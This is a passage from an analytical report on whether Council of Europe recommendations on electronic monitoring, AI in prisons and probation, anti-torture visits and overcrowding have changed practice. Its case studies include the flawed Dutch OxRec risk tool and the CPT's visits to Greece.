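The Confederation of European Probation, an association of probation services, has surveyed its field regularly. Its *Electronic Monitoring 2024* (2024) reports 28 jurisdictions' answers to a questionnaire that included several subjects the recommendation covers. Tagging had grown a great deal by then. In Belgium, the number of people on tags rose from 1,295 at the end of 2012, by Nellis's figures, to 3,023 in March 2024. The Dutch figure had risen from 367 to 995 since the five-jurisdiction study.

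Some 64 per cent of respondents reported that their laws and policies complied fully or substantially with the recommendation, and 11 per cent reported partial compliance. The other 25 per cent did not know or gave an unclear answer, although their own services had chosen them to answer questions about tagging. Hucklesby and colleagues could reasonably suspect that they had asked too early, but that explanation no longer works for responses given in 2024, ten years after the recommendation.

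Only nine respondents could say what percentage of their tagging was standalone, meaning that the person gets a tag and no other supervision or support. Flanders reported that all its pre-trial and court-ordered tagging was standalone. Portugal reported the same for these uses and for early release, and Lithuania gave 40 per cent for court orders and 80 per cent for early release. Catalonia acknowledged a conflict with the recommendation, because its judges can impose a tag as the only obligation, while it understood the text to mean that professional help should always accompany a tag. Belgium had been moving towards standalone tagging since 2016, when it became available there as a sentence in its own right. The 2013 draft commentary had warned that standalone use carried a particular risk of net-widening, meaning that courts tag people who would never have gone to prison.

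Independent inspection was also patchy. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents reported that an outside body inspected their tagging service, 42 per cent reported none and 19 per cent were unsure. The inspecting bodies included parliamentary ombudsmen in Denmark, Finland and Norway, and the data protection authority in Estonia.

Thirty-five per cent of jurisdictions routinely published statistics and 54 per cent did not. Only 23 per cent, about six jurisdictions, had carried out internal research on tagging since 2020, so at least 12 of the 18 that reported full or substantial compliance reported no research of their own. Rule 40 recommends independent research, and outsiders may have studied some of these jurisdictions. It is just as likely that officials rating their compliance think first of the rules about offenders and forget the one about evaluation.

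The one clear improvement was that by 2024 both Flanders and Wallonia routinely published their figures in dedicated statistical publications, whereas no jurisdiction in the five-country study had routinely published its figures in 2016. Within a decade, Belgium had therefore moved closer to the recommendation on transparency but further from it on standalone tagging. The survey does not show whether the recommendation influenced either change, because the Confederation did not ask respondents the reasons for any changes.

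The survey has other weaknesses as evidence of causation. Respondents described their own services, and the compliance question covered laws and policies but not practice. The 2013 and 2024 questionnaires went to overlapping but different sets of countries, and they did not produce comparable shares for standalone tagging or inspection. Over the same years, EU data protection law changed and GPS became cheaper and more common, both of which would have affected how states used tags.

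The survey shows where practice has expanded beyond the recommendation, which does not deal with tagging inside prisons, according to the draft commentary. Finland and Sweden were already monitoring inmates of open prisons in 2013. By 2024, seven jurisdictions tagged prisoners, including Finland, which tagged 510 people in seven prisons. Officials in these jurisdictions could follow all 40 rules and still have no guidance on one of their main uses of the technology.

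### The recommendation on AI

The AI text resembles its predecessor in length and layout, with 30 numbered rules after some general provisions. According to the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024), a service should use AI only when strictly necessary and in the way that least harms human rights (rule 4). When a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights, there should be a procedure for human review and an effective way to complain (rule 6). Software may manage case files and raise an alert when an offender breaks a condition, but final responsibility stays with the professionals (rule 18).

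Rule 20 leaves decisions to humans and limits the use of risk assessment results to risk management. To make risk assessment tools accurate, the data behind them should be sufficiently representative of the people they affect (rule 7), and developers should deal with bias (rule 19).

Independent evaluators should regularly examine the systems for both intended and unintended outcomes (rule 28), and the initial funding should account for the cost. This improves on the tagging text, where rule 40 calls for research without mentioning who will pay for it. The general provisions are also firmer on contractors than rule 9 of the tagging text. Public authorities remain fully responsible and should ensure that private companies follow the same standards, and the ministers want the text to reach those companies.

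Taneva, the penological council's secretary, told Justice Trends before the ministers adopted the text that the drafters had kept it broad enough to help every service, however much AI it used. This was sensible because some services had hardly started using AI, but breadth also made the tagging recommendation so easy to comply with. Several of the AI rules have the same problem. Explanations need only be possible "at a reasonable level", and nobody has defined what counts as a regular interval. Other rules would be easier to check, since an inspector can find out whether a person reviewed a decision, whether a complaints procedure exists, and who last evaluated the software.

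Strict necessity is the hardest term in the text to interpret. If a service took it literally, it could not use AI for anything that staff could do without it, which would exclude most of the clerical uses that the drafters recommended. It would also exclude the repetitive tasks that Taneva suggested handing over, such as opening doors and distributing food, which prisons have long done without AI. If a service reads the term loosely, as "useful enough to justify the intrusion", rule 4 will rarely prevent a use of AI. Services will probably apply the strict reading to surveillance and the loose one to paperwork, but the text does not make that distinction.

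The text also provides for regular review. Under rule 30, the recommendation itself should be reviewed and revised, and under rule 28 evaluators should look at the tools. Both reviews could be carried out without finding out whether the recommendation had changed what any service does. The ministers could have filled this gap by asking governments to report on results.

### Translations, meetings and training

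The ministers asked governments to translate and circulate the recommendation. Latvia's state language centre, the Valsts valodas centrs, published its translation, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2025), in August 2025, ten months after adoption.

EuroPris, an association of European prison services, has helped explain the recommendation by holding a webinar on it. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* summarises the discussion, which covered how services should use the recommendation and whether they could formally pledge support. The panellists suggested that a service draft its own AI policy in line with the text and work the recommendation's principles into its existing procedures. A policy that borrowed the recommendation's wording would be good evidence that the recommendation had influenced the service.

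The panel was less encouraging about how many services were ready to do this. They thought western European and Nordic countries were better prepared than most, and that awareness of AI among prison authorities was inconsistent. Some governments had to deal with overcrowding and staff shortages first. When asked whether the drafters had consulted civil society, the panellists said that experts had done most of the work and that the panel would welcome public comments now that the text was out. By contrast, campaigners had been able to send line-by-line amendments to the European Prison Rules.

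Probation services have meanwhile begun to write their own guidance. On 28 April 2026 a group of experts presented new practice recommendations on AI in probation, according to the Confederation of European Probation's *CEP Expert Group on Technology* (2026). The recommendations are advice from a professional association and have no formal link to the Committee of Ministers. In a poll at the meeting, around half of the participants said they already used AI in probation, for administration, policy analysis, translation and training, and in frontline staff's case-record systems. People who attend an online meeting about technology probably use AI more than their colleagues, so the share across European probation services is likely to be lower.

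The participants agreed that AI should assist staff and never replace human judgment, which is also the main idea of the Council of Europe's recommendation. The Confederation's account of the meeting describes a presentation on EU legislation but does not mention the recommendation. The two groups may share a view that probation officers commonly held long before either group wrote it down, and had already applied to electronic tags.

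The Confederation of European Probation also ran a week-long course in Barcelona in autumn 2026 on core skills in digital probation, with 26 participants. Courses, webinars and translations fall under awareness, which is one of the four levels at which a standard can have an effect and the one where the tagging recommendation did worst. If these efforts continue, researchers who repeat the awareness question for the AI text may find greater awareness than Hucklesby's team did.

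### A risk score in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation services adopted OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, in 2018, six years before the AI recommendation. It also affects prisoners, because probation officers advise on early release. An officer enters 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use. The software then calculates the probability that the person will reoffend within two years and classifies the risk as low, medium or high. Officers used it about 44,000 times a year, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

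The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the tool in 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* in February 2026. It found that the software had contained errors since the day it went into use. Programmers had swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it, so the tool set the risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectorate simulated all possible inputs with and without the errors and estimated that about 21 per cent of the results for general reoffending fell into the wrong category, 14 per cent too low and 7 per cent too high. For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent of the results were in the wrong category.

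The model had other problems that correct software would not have solved. The developers had built it on data from Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch applied it to suspects and to offenders who had never been in prison. They also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 characteristics, for instance by counting voluntary work as a job. The model scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To avoid asking about migration background, the service gave everyone the same fraction of the Swedish model's weight for it. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

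Much of this conflicts with the AI recommendation. Swedish prisoners are not representative of Dutch suspects, which rule 7 would require them to be. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in 2020 that the tool could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation services concluded that it did not discriminate and took no measures, although two of the characteristics it used, income and a neighbourhood score, can stand in for ethnic origin. An independent evaluation of the kind described in rule 28 took place seven years after the tool came into use. The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that the ministry had learned the nature and extent of the problems from the inspectorate.

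On paper, the Dutch followed Rule 20. Officers made the recommendation to the court and could depart from the score if they gave reasons. The inspectorate found, however, that the service sometimes encouraged officers to adopt the score, and that an internal podcast told them their own judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. Officers could not see which characteristics had raised a score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it. Compliance with the first part of the rule is also in doubt, because officers put the score in their reports to prosecutors and judges, and the inspectorate found references to it in 97 published court decisions. The recommendation leaves open whether a judge who reads a risk score before sentencing is engaged in "risk management".

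The probation services suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026 and accepted all the inspectorate's recommendations. State practice had moved towards the Council of Europe's recommendation within 16 months of its adoption. This would count as a success in a tally of compliance, but the documents suggest that the change had other causes. The inspectorate said it began supervising algorithms because of earlier Dutch scandals over childcare benefits and student finance. It told the probation services to meet Dutch government guidelines, the national human rights institute's test for profiling, and EU law on data protection and AI. In the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary listed much the same standards. Neither list includes the Council of Europe's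 recommendation.

The ministry wants OxRec back in use once the services have corrected it, and promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. Four days after the suspension, the tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still had an empty field for the impact assessment.

The probation services and the inspectorate also disagreed about whether OxRec was AI, the subject of the recommendation. The services had told the inspectorate that it was not, since it does not keep learning from new data. The inspectorate applied the definition in the EU's AI Act and concluded that it was, but accepted that three older risk tools for sex offenders were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules by hand. The Council of Europe's definition also depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output. In England and Wales, the main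 assessment tool, OASys, uses statistical scores to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) does not classify OASys as AI, although it counts statistical prediction models among the AI technologies it discusses. A service can therefore follow the recommendation fully for a chatbot but consider it irrelevant to the score that helps decide who goes to prison.

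### Note-taking in England and Wales

Probation officers in England and Wales use AI mostly for clerical work. Justice Transcribe, which the government developed in-house, records and summarises meetings between officers and the people they supervise. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, it summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and early June 2026 and reportedly halved the time spent on notes. Another tool searches the case-management system for notes that are close in meaning to a query, even if the wording differs or words are misspelled.

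Neither tool decides anything about an offender, so rule 20 does not apply, and rule 18 permits AI in managing case files as long as professionals keep final responsibility. Rule 4 is harder to apply. The service took notes before it had the software, so it is hard to claim that the software is strictly necessary, but officers with heavy caseloads may have no other realistic way to find time for the people they supervise.

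The reported time savings do not amount to the independent evaluation that rule 28 recommends. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues doubt that less typing will automatically mean better relationships, since taking notes by hand may be part of how an officer engages with someone. Officers also have to check what the software writes. Saving time for some staff can create work for others. When police in Hertfordshire tried using a language model to write witness statements, the officers who took the statements saved time, but disclosure officers and prosecutors had more work because the prosecution had to disclose every version the tool produced.

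More intrusive uses are under discussion. In May 2025, the Independent Sentencing Review suggested AI tools that would analyse the behaviour and compliance history of people on probation, and raised the possibility of combining them with facial recognition to follow a person's movements in public spaces. Under rule 17 of the AI recommendation, biometric recognition in electronic monitoring should be proportionate, under regular human control and used only when strictly necessary. That rule would be hard to apply in England and Wales, because police there were already using location data from tags without any regulation when Hucklesby's team visited.

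## The anti-torture committee's visits and their effects

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), has visited prisons and other places of detention across Europe since 1990. The Council sends nobody to check whether probation services follow its recommendations on tagging or AI.

### A binding right of entry

The committee's powers come from a treaty, the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture, which the Council opened for signature in 1987 and all 46 members have joined. According to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026), each party must admit the committee to any place where a public authority deprives people of their liberty, including prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals, immigration centres and military cells. Delegations may move around inside without restriction, obtain the information they need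 and interview detainees in private. A government that kept them out would break international law.

The committee makes periodic visits to every state and ad hoc visits when it sees a particular reason. O'Connell and Rogan write in *Monitoring Prisons in Europe* that a government knows about a year ahead that a periodic visit is due, but not the dates, and gets very little notice of an ad hoc one. After each visit the committee sends the government a report with recommendations.

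The legal obligation is much weaker here because the recommendations are nonbinding, but the treaty does oblige states to cooperate. Arnaut (2019) reminded the Council's Parliamentary Assembly in *Improving follow-up to CPT recommendations* that the committee takes cooperation to include decisive action to improve matters in the light of its recommendations. On that reading, a government may reject a particular recommendation but may not disregard them all.

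The committee's only sanction, under Article 10(2), is a public statement, which it may make if a state fails to cooperate or refuses to improve the situation in the light of its recommendations. It must first let the state give its views, and two-thirds of its members must vote in favour. By November 2021 it had made 477 visits and issued ten such statements.

The committee also writes its own standards, on which governments have no vote. One limits solitary confinement as a punishment to 14 days. An updated standard on health care in prison, adopted in November 2025, says prisoners should get care at least equal to that available outside, from staff free of pressure from the prison authorities. Prison services therefore face two sets of nonbinding standards, one that their own officials helped to negotiate and one that inspectors wrote.

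### One visit, from arrival to publication

Greece has not agreed to automatic publication, but its government has released the committee's reports one by one, so anyone can follow a recent visit from start to finish.

The committee began a 12-day periodic visit to Greece on 20 January 2025, its 21st visit to the country. According to the CPT's *Visit Report Greece January 2025* (2026), the delegation consisted of five committee members, three staff and four outside experts, including two psychiatrists and the deputy chief inspector of prisons for England and Wales. They went to nine prisons and several police stations, and met ministers and the Greek ombudsman.

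Greece's cooperation with the delegation was generally excellent, with one exception. A 37-year-old Pakistani man had died in an Athens police station in September 2024, his body covered with bruises, and Greece did not provide the autopsy report despite several requests. The treaty entitles the committee to such information, so Greece had fallen short of a binding duty. The committee repeated the request in its own report, but it could do little more than if Greece had ignored a recommendation, because Article 10(2) provides the same sanction for both failures.

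Before leaving on 31 January, the delegation gave the authorities its preliminary findings. It also made two immediate observations, which the treaty allows for urgent matters. One asked Greece to stop using two dilapidated and unhygienic segregation cells at Patras Prison until it had renovated them. The other asked for proper treatment for three sick prisoners, including a woman with breast cancer. The committee confirmed both by letter on 13 February, and in April the Greek authorities reported the measures they had taken.

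The committee adopted the full report in early July and sent it to Athens on 25 July, asking Greece to report within six months on what it had done to implement the recommendations. The full report came out on 4 March 2026, 13 months after the delegation left.

By the time of the visit, Greece had faced the threat of a public statement for several years. The committee had started the Article 10(2) procedure in 2021 because it had seen no tangible progress on prison conditions since 2011. The procedure does not always lead to a statement, and the committee used the time for talks with ministers in 2022 and 2023. On 19 June 2025, shortly before adopting its report, it met ministers at the prime minister's office, where they presented a costed five-year plan for the prison system. The committee decided against a statement but kept the procedure open at least until it received Greece's reply.

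### Publication and Russia's withdrawal

Reports stay confidential unless the government asks for publication, and most governments do ask. By the end of 2025 the committee had sent 519 reports to current member states and published 496 of them. Türkiye accounted for seven of the 23 that were still confidential. Some of the others, including the Greek one, were awaiting publication.

A growing number of states have agreed in advance to let the committee publish its reports, so they cannot decide to withhold one after reading it. San Marino became the eighteenth to accept automatic publication in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in January and February 2026.

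The committee made 30 visits to Russia between 1998 and 2021 and wrote 27 reports, but Russia let it publish only four. The visits may have improved particular prisons, but outsiders have little evidence to judge this because the other 23 reports are still secret. Russia ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe in March 2022 but remained a party to the anti-torture treaty. On 30 October 2025 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty on 1 November 2026. The committee's binding right of entry lasts only as long as a state chooses to remain in the treaty. The committee's president, Alan Mitchell, wrote that no independent external body would be left to monitor detention in Russia.

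The committee was busier in 2025 than ever. It made 22 visits to 20 countries over 208 days, entering 74 prisons and 69 police and other law enforcement establishments. Extra money from Germany and from a fund that member states set up after the Covid-19 pandemic paid for four of the visits. Only eight of the 22 visits were periodic. At that rate a state would wait almost six years for its turn, whereas O'Connell and Rogan give four to five years as the usual interval. The other 14 were ad hoc, so the committee increasingly goes where it expects problems. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it makes the reports harder to use as a measure of how European prisons are changing.

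### Did prisons improve after the visits?

Meehan (2009) tried to measure the committee's effect directly in *Human Rights Imprisoned*. He coded 80 published reports on visits made between 1990 and 2004, which gave him data on 247 visits to places of imprisonment in 33 countries. He looked at how far institutions failed to comply with the committee's rules on safeguards against ill-treatment, material conditions, activities, health care, contact with the outside world and the treatment of segregated prisoners.

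Meehan concluded that the treaty and the visits had improved human rights in places of imprisonment, but his abstract does not state the size of the improvement. It describes the project as the first to use coded committee reports as data, and he considered them a viable source for systematic analysis.

The committee's reports can show change from one visit to the next, but no coding of them can show what joining the treaty changed. The committee has no right to enter a country's prisons until that country joins, so the reports contain no measurements from before. There is also no obvious comparison group, since every member state has joined. Between 1990 and 2004, much of eastern Europe was also rewriting its criminal law after communism and preparing to join the EU, so prisons there might have improved without any visits.

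The choice of prisons causes a further problem. A delegation may visit a prison because it heard about an unusually violent year there. The next year would probably have been calmer anyway, so a second visit would find an improvement that the first did not cause. If the second delegation goes to a different prison in the same country, a better report may only mean that that prison was already better.

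Another limitation is that the data come from the committee's own reports. If the committee becomes stricter over time, a prison that has not changed will look worse in a later report, and a real improvement may not show up in the figures. Confidentiality could bias the figures in the other direction, because Meehan could code only the reports that governments had released, and a government can withhold its most damaging report and release a milder one.

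Tiszalök prison in Hungary shows how easily a researcher coding the committee's reports could misread them. The committee recorded ill-treatment by staff there in 2023. When it returned in spring 2025, several prisoners said that the abuse had continued after the first visit, but the committee noted that the situation had improved substantially since a change of management at the end of 2024. A dataset would show this as a visit followed by an improvement, though the committee does not claim credit for it. The 2023 findings may have helped to bring about the change of management, but the ill-treatment continued for a year or more after the first visit.

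Meehan's study is reasonable evidence that the institutions in the published reports moved closer to the committee's standards, but weaker evidence that the visits caused this. A stronger design would compare prisons the committee visited with similar ones it did not, using records it had no part in writing, such as complaints or national inspectors' findings.

Most later researchers have studied governments' written replies to the committee. Tom Daems developed a way of classifying Belgium's replies, and Lappi-Seppälä and Koskenniemi extended it to the Nordic countries. Their categories are acceptance, disagreement, non-compliance (the state does not contest the finding but promises nothing), evasion, and providing further information. The replies show what ministry officials are willing to put in writing, but not whether practice changed, since a state may promise a change without making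 it or make one after refusing.

### What prisoners and staff noticed

In 2019, O'Connell and Rogan instead interviewed 19 prisoners and 11 staff at Ullersmo, a men's prison in Norway, and 11 prisoners and 10 staff in the women's wing of Edinburgh prison in Scotland. All of them had been there when the committee visited in 2018. The researchers compared the interviewees' opinions of particular recommendations with each government's reply to the committee.

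| Recommendation | Government's reply | Prisoners and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Norway: health staff should hand out medicines | Disagreed | Mostly agreed |
| Norway: let prisoners undress in stages for strip searches | Disagreed | Agreed, and some said it already happened |
| Norway: only staff of the same sex should carry out searches | Agreed in principle but could not guarantee it | Mostly agreed |
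| Norway: search only after assessing the individual's risk | Disagreed | Mostly opposed |
| Scotland: give women equal access to work and activities | Agreed | Agreed, but some staff worried about how |
| Scotland: ask new arrivals about past abuse | Agreed | Mixed |

The best evidence of an effect comes from the recommendation that prisoners undress in stages during searches, so that they are never completely naked. The Norwegian government replied that this would create more security problems. But prisoners at Ullersmo said that officers had recently started searching this way, and some were sure that the idea had come from the committee. They were guessing at the cause, and O'Connell and Rogan did not trace the decision through the prison's records. If the prisoners were right, the recommendation changed daily practice in a prison even though the government had rejected it, and a researcher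 who coded only the official reply would wrongly have counted it as a failure.

On risk assessment, most prisoners and staff took the government's side. They argued that if officers searched only prisoners they considered risky, other prisoners would force the low-risk ones to smuggle drugs. Some prisoners wanted no strip searches at all and saw little point in improving them. On medicines, staff took the committee's side. Prison officers at Ullersmo had to hand them out in the evenings and at weekends, and all 11 staff interviewed wanted this to change, partly because they did not know what they were giving out. Several prisoners thought the committee had missed a bigger problem, the long wait for treatment.

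The Scottish government accepted both of the committee's recommendations, but the people who would carry them out had reservations. One officer feared that the prison would achieve equality by locking up men and women alike. Several interviewees doubted that the first hours in prison were the time to ask a woman about sexual abuse, and some officers did not think they were the right people to ask it. All the women interviewed still thought the question was worth asking, but in a better way.

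Prisoners also described how prisons prepare for inspectors. One woman in Edinburgh welcomed the cleaning because it left the wing a little cleaner for those who lived there. Another said that things change for a couple of days and go back to normal once the visitors have left. These preparations benefit prisoners slightly, but they make the committee's reports less reliable as data. If managers get better at preparing over the years, successive reports will describe improvements that don't last beyond the visits.

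Many of the prisoners doubted that the committee could change much but were glad it existed, because somebody outside was taking an interest in them. An evaluator who counts implemented recommendations would not record that.

The study covers 51 people in two countries that cooperate well with the committee, and prison officials decided which prisoners were eligible for interview. O'Connell and Rogan do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere, and interviews in a country where staff beat prisoners would probably have covered different subjects.

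### Progress and relapse in 2025

In its review of 2025, the CPT reports the clearest progress in policing. Officers in most countries no longer ill-treat suspects to obtain confessions. Allegations of excessive force, particularly during police interviews, have become less frequent in many countries. Most European countries now have laws that entitle people who are arrested to see a lawyer quickly, to be informed of their rights and, in most cases, to have a relative or friend told. Access to a doctor is still a problem in several countries.

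Practice has not kept up with the law. Police forces apply these safeguards unevenly, often within the same country, and remote areas have additional difficulties. In Greece in January 2025, the delegation heard credible allegations that police officers had slapped, punched and kicked people, apparently in some cases to make suspects confess. Many people said they had been unable to contact a relative or a lawyer at the start of their detention. The new legislation is also not due to the committee alone, since the Strasbourg court has demanded early access to a lawyer too, partly on the basis of the committee's standards.

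Mitchell also warned that ill-treatment had begun to reappear in places that had made real progress against it. He linked this to weaker oversight bodies, a sense of impunity, too few staff and overcrowded prisons, where the committee often found less than two square metres of living space per person. States had not carried out some old recommendations. In November 2025 Mitchell led talks with Irish ministers in Dublin on recommendations, many of which were years old. In Moldova, the authorities had done little about an informal hierarchy in which dominant prisoners intimidate those at the bottom, and Latvia had made only limited progress against a similar one. Four Romanian forensic psychiatric hospitals still had serious problems in autumn 2024 that the committee had raised after a visit in 2022.

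In its general report published in 2015, the committee complained that it kept having to repeat recommendations and that some governments replied by citing their legislation. Ten years later, some governments were still answering findings of police violence by quoting the legal rules, as if these proved the abuse could not have happened.

The evidence for progress is stronger than the evidence for relapse. The committee gives no yearly Europe-wide count of allegations, and it chose most of its 2025 destinations because of concerns about them, so it was bound to see more bad places than a random sample would contain. This bias makes its remarks about relapse less reliable, but it makes the progress on police interviews more convincing, because delegations that went looking for problems still heard fewer complaints.

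Progress also came mostly where a state can act through a new law, better training or firmer supervision of police officers. It stalled where a government would have had to hire staff, replace large dormitories with cells or send fewer people to prison. Spain's record on the Council's penal recommendations is similar, in that its prison regime improved but sentences became longer.

### Belgium's draft law on prison strikes

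In 2017, Belgium had no law guaranteeing prisoners a minimum level of service during prison officers' strikes. The anti-torture committee issued a public statement about Belgium on 13 July that year. According to Arnaut, the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee discussed the statement three months later with the head of the Belgian delegation and Mark Kelly, who had led the anti-torture committee's visit, and decided to revisit the subject after a year. At a hearing in October 2018, an expert for the anti-torture committee reported that the Belgian parliament would soon discuss a draft law with provisions on minimum service.

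Arnaut considers this an example of how dialogue and political support in the Assembly can help bring about improvements the committee has recommended. The evidence is better than for most claims of this kind. The committee objected to one specific gap, a draft law to fill it was ready 15 months later, and politicians from other countries had asked about progress in the meantime. But Belgian ministers also had domestic reasons to want prisons to function during the strikes. And the draft law would benefit prisoners only if enough staff came to work during the next strike.

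That followed only when the committee issued a public statement. The same expert pointed out that the committee resorts to one only after a government has seriously failed to act on its recommendations. Arnaut therefore wanted national parliaments to question ministers as soon as a visit report arrives. They need to be able to read the report to do that, and his draft resolution also invited states to accept automatic publication.

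### Greece since the dictatorship

Few governments have resisted European criticism of their prisons for as long as Greece's. *Carceral moderation and the Janus face of international pressure*, by Xenakis and Cheliotis, begins with the period before the anti-torture committee existed. The military regime that seized power in 1967 tortured political prisoners, and in December 1969 it left the Council of Europe before the other members could expel it. Its allies kept selling it weapons. Greece rejoined after the regime fell in 1974 and ratified the anti-torture treaty in 1991.

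Greek governments often answered the committee's reports by calling its criticisms unfounded, describing abuses as isolated incidents or saying that most other European countries treated prisoners worse. When they accepted a criticism, they tended to blame a lack of money and staff. In March 2011 the committee made a public statement on Greece, only the sixth in its history. A month earlier the Strasbourg court had ruled against Greece in *Nisiotis*, which gave its name to a group of cases about Greek prison conditions. *Prisons in Greece* (Tsitselikis 2018) lists about 30 such judgments from 2011 to 2018, with more than 1,200 applicants. English courts also refused to extradite people to Greece because of its prisons.

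In April 2015 the Greek parliament passed a law that made it easier for prisoners to get parole and harder to imprison young people. The number of prisoners fell by nearly a fifth in 18 months, from 11,602 to 9,422, the largest drop in more than three decades. The justice minister defended the law by citing the 191 cases over prison conditions pending against Greece in Strasbourg and the cost of losing them. According to ministerial figures, 16 judgments between 2011 and 2015 had cost €1,646,000.

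The law came four years after the committee's public statement, so the statement alone does not explain it. The left-wing party Syriza had taken office in January 2015, and *What's Left?* (Cheliotis and Xenakis 2021) describes it as exceptionally sensitive to prison matters. The minister needed an argument against prosecutors who opposed the law, and he cited the court. Xenakis and Cheliotis accept that nobody can say exactly how much of the reform was due to European pressure. The committee probably contributed indirectly, since the court often uses its reports as evidence.

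The gains did not last, and the number of prisoners was rising again by 2018. The ministry was also recalculating its prisons' capacity. The official capacity of one prison in Crete doubled from 105 to 210, which Tsitselikis considers manipulation. After July 2019 a new government created more offences and lengthened sentences. By July 2025 Greece had 12,449 prisoners, about as many as at the 2014 peak.

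Xenakis and Cheliotis do not think a lack of money explains this record. Fewer pre-trial detentions and more parole cost nothing, and with the 2015 law a determined government reduced the number of prisoners despite opposition from prosecutors. Judges had often undermined earlier reforms of this kind by continuing to order pre-trial detention and rarely granting early release. Xenakis and Cheliotis also argue that harsh prisons were politically useful because they intimidated poor and migrant workers into accepting bad jobs and gave other Greeks someone to look down on. That claim would be hard to test, and the article offers no direct evidence that ministers thought this way.

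Their argument about the EU is better documented. While the committee and the court were asking Greece to treat detained migrants better, European governments were threatening to expel it from the Schengen area, Europe's zone of travel without border checks, unless it controlled its border more strictly. In response, Greece built prison-like asylum centres in 2012 and opened detention camps in 2016. Xenakis and Cheliotis conclude that this pressure was more effective than pressure from the committee or the court. However, their argument applies mainly to immigration detention and explains much less about conditions in ordinary prisons.

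Greece's continuing prison violations are also hard to blame on the nonbinding form of the committee's recommendations, because its governments have faced binding judgments and damages over the same prisons. The European Court of Human Rights was still finding violations in January and March 2025. The judgments helped a minister who already wanted reform, but they did not stop the next government from reversing course.

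The Article 10(2) procedure that the committee opened in 2021 has so far produced a properly costed plan with a realistic timetable, which earlier criticism did not. The CPT thought Greece's strategic plan for 2018 to 2020, later extended to 2023, lacked both. Under the new plan, presented in June 2025, the prime minister's office is to check progress every month. The committee called the plan a significant and promising step and asked for updates twice a year. A threat of publicity may give ministers more reason to negotiate than a statement that is already public, although the pending cases in Strasbourg and the state of the prisons also gave them reasons to act. The plan includes €268 million to build eight prisons and enlarge two, which would bring the system to 14,700 places by 2030, when the Greek authorities estimate there could be 14,500 prisoners.

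## Prison overcrowding despite decades of recommendations

Greece's plan to reduce prison overcrowding includes eight new prisons. Since 1999 the Council of Europe has advised governments to send fewer people to prison, because extra cells rarely solve overcrowding for long. This advice is easier to test than most of the Council's penal standards because its aim is clear, governments have had more than 25 years to act on it, and researchers publish annual figures on prisoners and prison places in the member states.

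### What the ministers recommended in 1999

The ministers gave the advice in Recommendation No. R (99) 22, on prison overcrowding and "prison population inflation". According to the Council of Europe's *White Paper on Prison Overcrowding* (2016), the recommendation's basic principle is that states should imprison people only as a last resort. States should give courts a range of community sanctions, which are penalties served outside prison, such as probation or unpaid work. They should also consider decriminalising some offences or no longer punishing them with prison, and enlarge their prisons only in exceptional cases.

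Other parts recommend measures for the stages of a criminal case. Before trial, prosecutors should be able to drop cases or settle them out of court, and judges should have alternatives to detaining suspects. At sentencing, judges should make more use of community sanctions, shorten prison terms by combining them with other measures, and know how full the prisons are. After sentencing, the state needs enough staff and services to supervise people in the community. Overcrowded prisons should give inmates more time out of their cells, more family visits and more home leave.

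Much of the advice in the 1999 recommendation was older. The Council of Europe's *Compendium of Conventions, Recommendations and Resolutions Relating to Prisons* (2019) leaves out a 1965 resolution on probation and suspended sentences and a 1976 one on alternatives to imprisonment because the 1999 text largely covers them. In 2001 the anti-torture committee (CPT) supported the recommendation and wanted close monitoring of how states carried it out. It wrote that a high crime rate could not convincingly explain why some states locked up so many people, and that the outlook of police and judges must be partly responsible. Fifteen years later, the white paper still described overcrowding as a serious problem. It made no new recommendations, on the grounds that those of 1999 were still valid.

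### The annual penal statistics

The University of Lausanne runs two annual surveys for the Council of Europe, SPACE I on prisons and SPACE II on probation. For SPACE I, the researchers send each prison service a questionnaire and query any answers that look inconsistent. They measure crowding by the number of inmates per 100 places, which they call prison density.

Prison density across Europe rose from 94.7 to 95.2 between 31 January 2024 and 31 January 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Serious overcrowding and increasing proportions of older and women detainees*. The full report on the same survey, *Prison Populations* (Aebi and Cocco, 2026), gives a median of 94.5 for January 2025. The 0.5-point rise is therefore smaller than the 0.7-point difference between two ways of summarising the 2025 data.

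Individual systems changed much more. The number with severe overcrowding rose from six to nine. Türkiye and France each had 131 inmates for every 100 places, Croatia had 123 and Italy 121. Malta, Cyprus, Hungary and Belgium had between 114 and 118, and Ireland had 112. Two years earlier, the Council of Europe had reported 100 for Türkiye, 101 for Croatia and 99 for Ireland. The nine do not include Slovenia, although Aebi and Cocco rank it above Türkiye and France in tables they updated six days after the Council announced the results.

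Published figures allow a rough comparison over 13 years:

| Year | More inmates than places | Median number of inmates per 100,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 22 of 47 countries | 127 |
| 2013 | 21 of 47 countries | 134 |
| 2014 | 13 of 47 countries | 124 |
| 2025 | 15 of 50 prison systems, including Slovenia | 110 |

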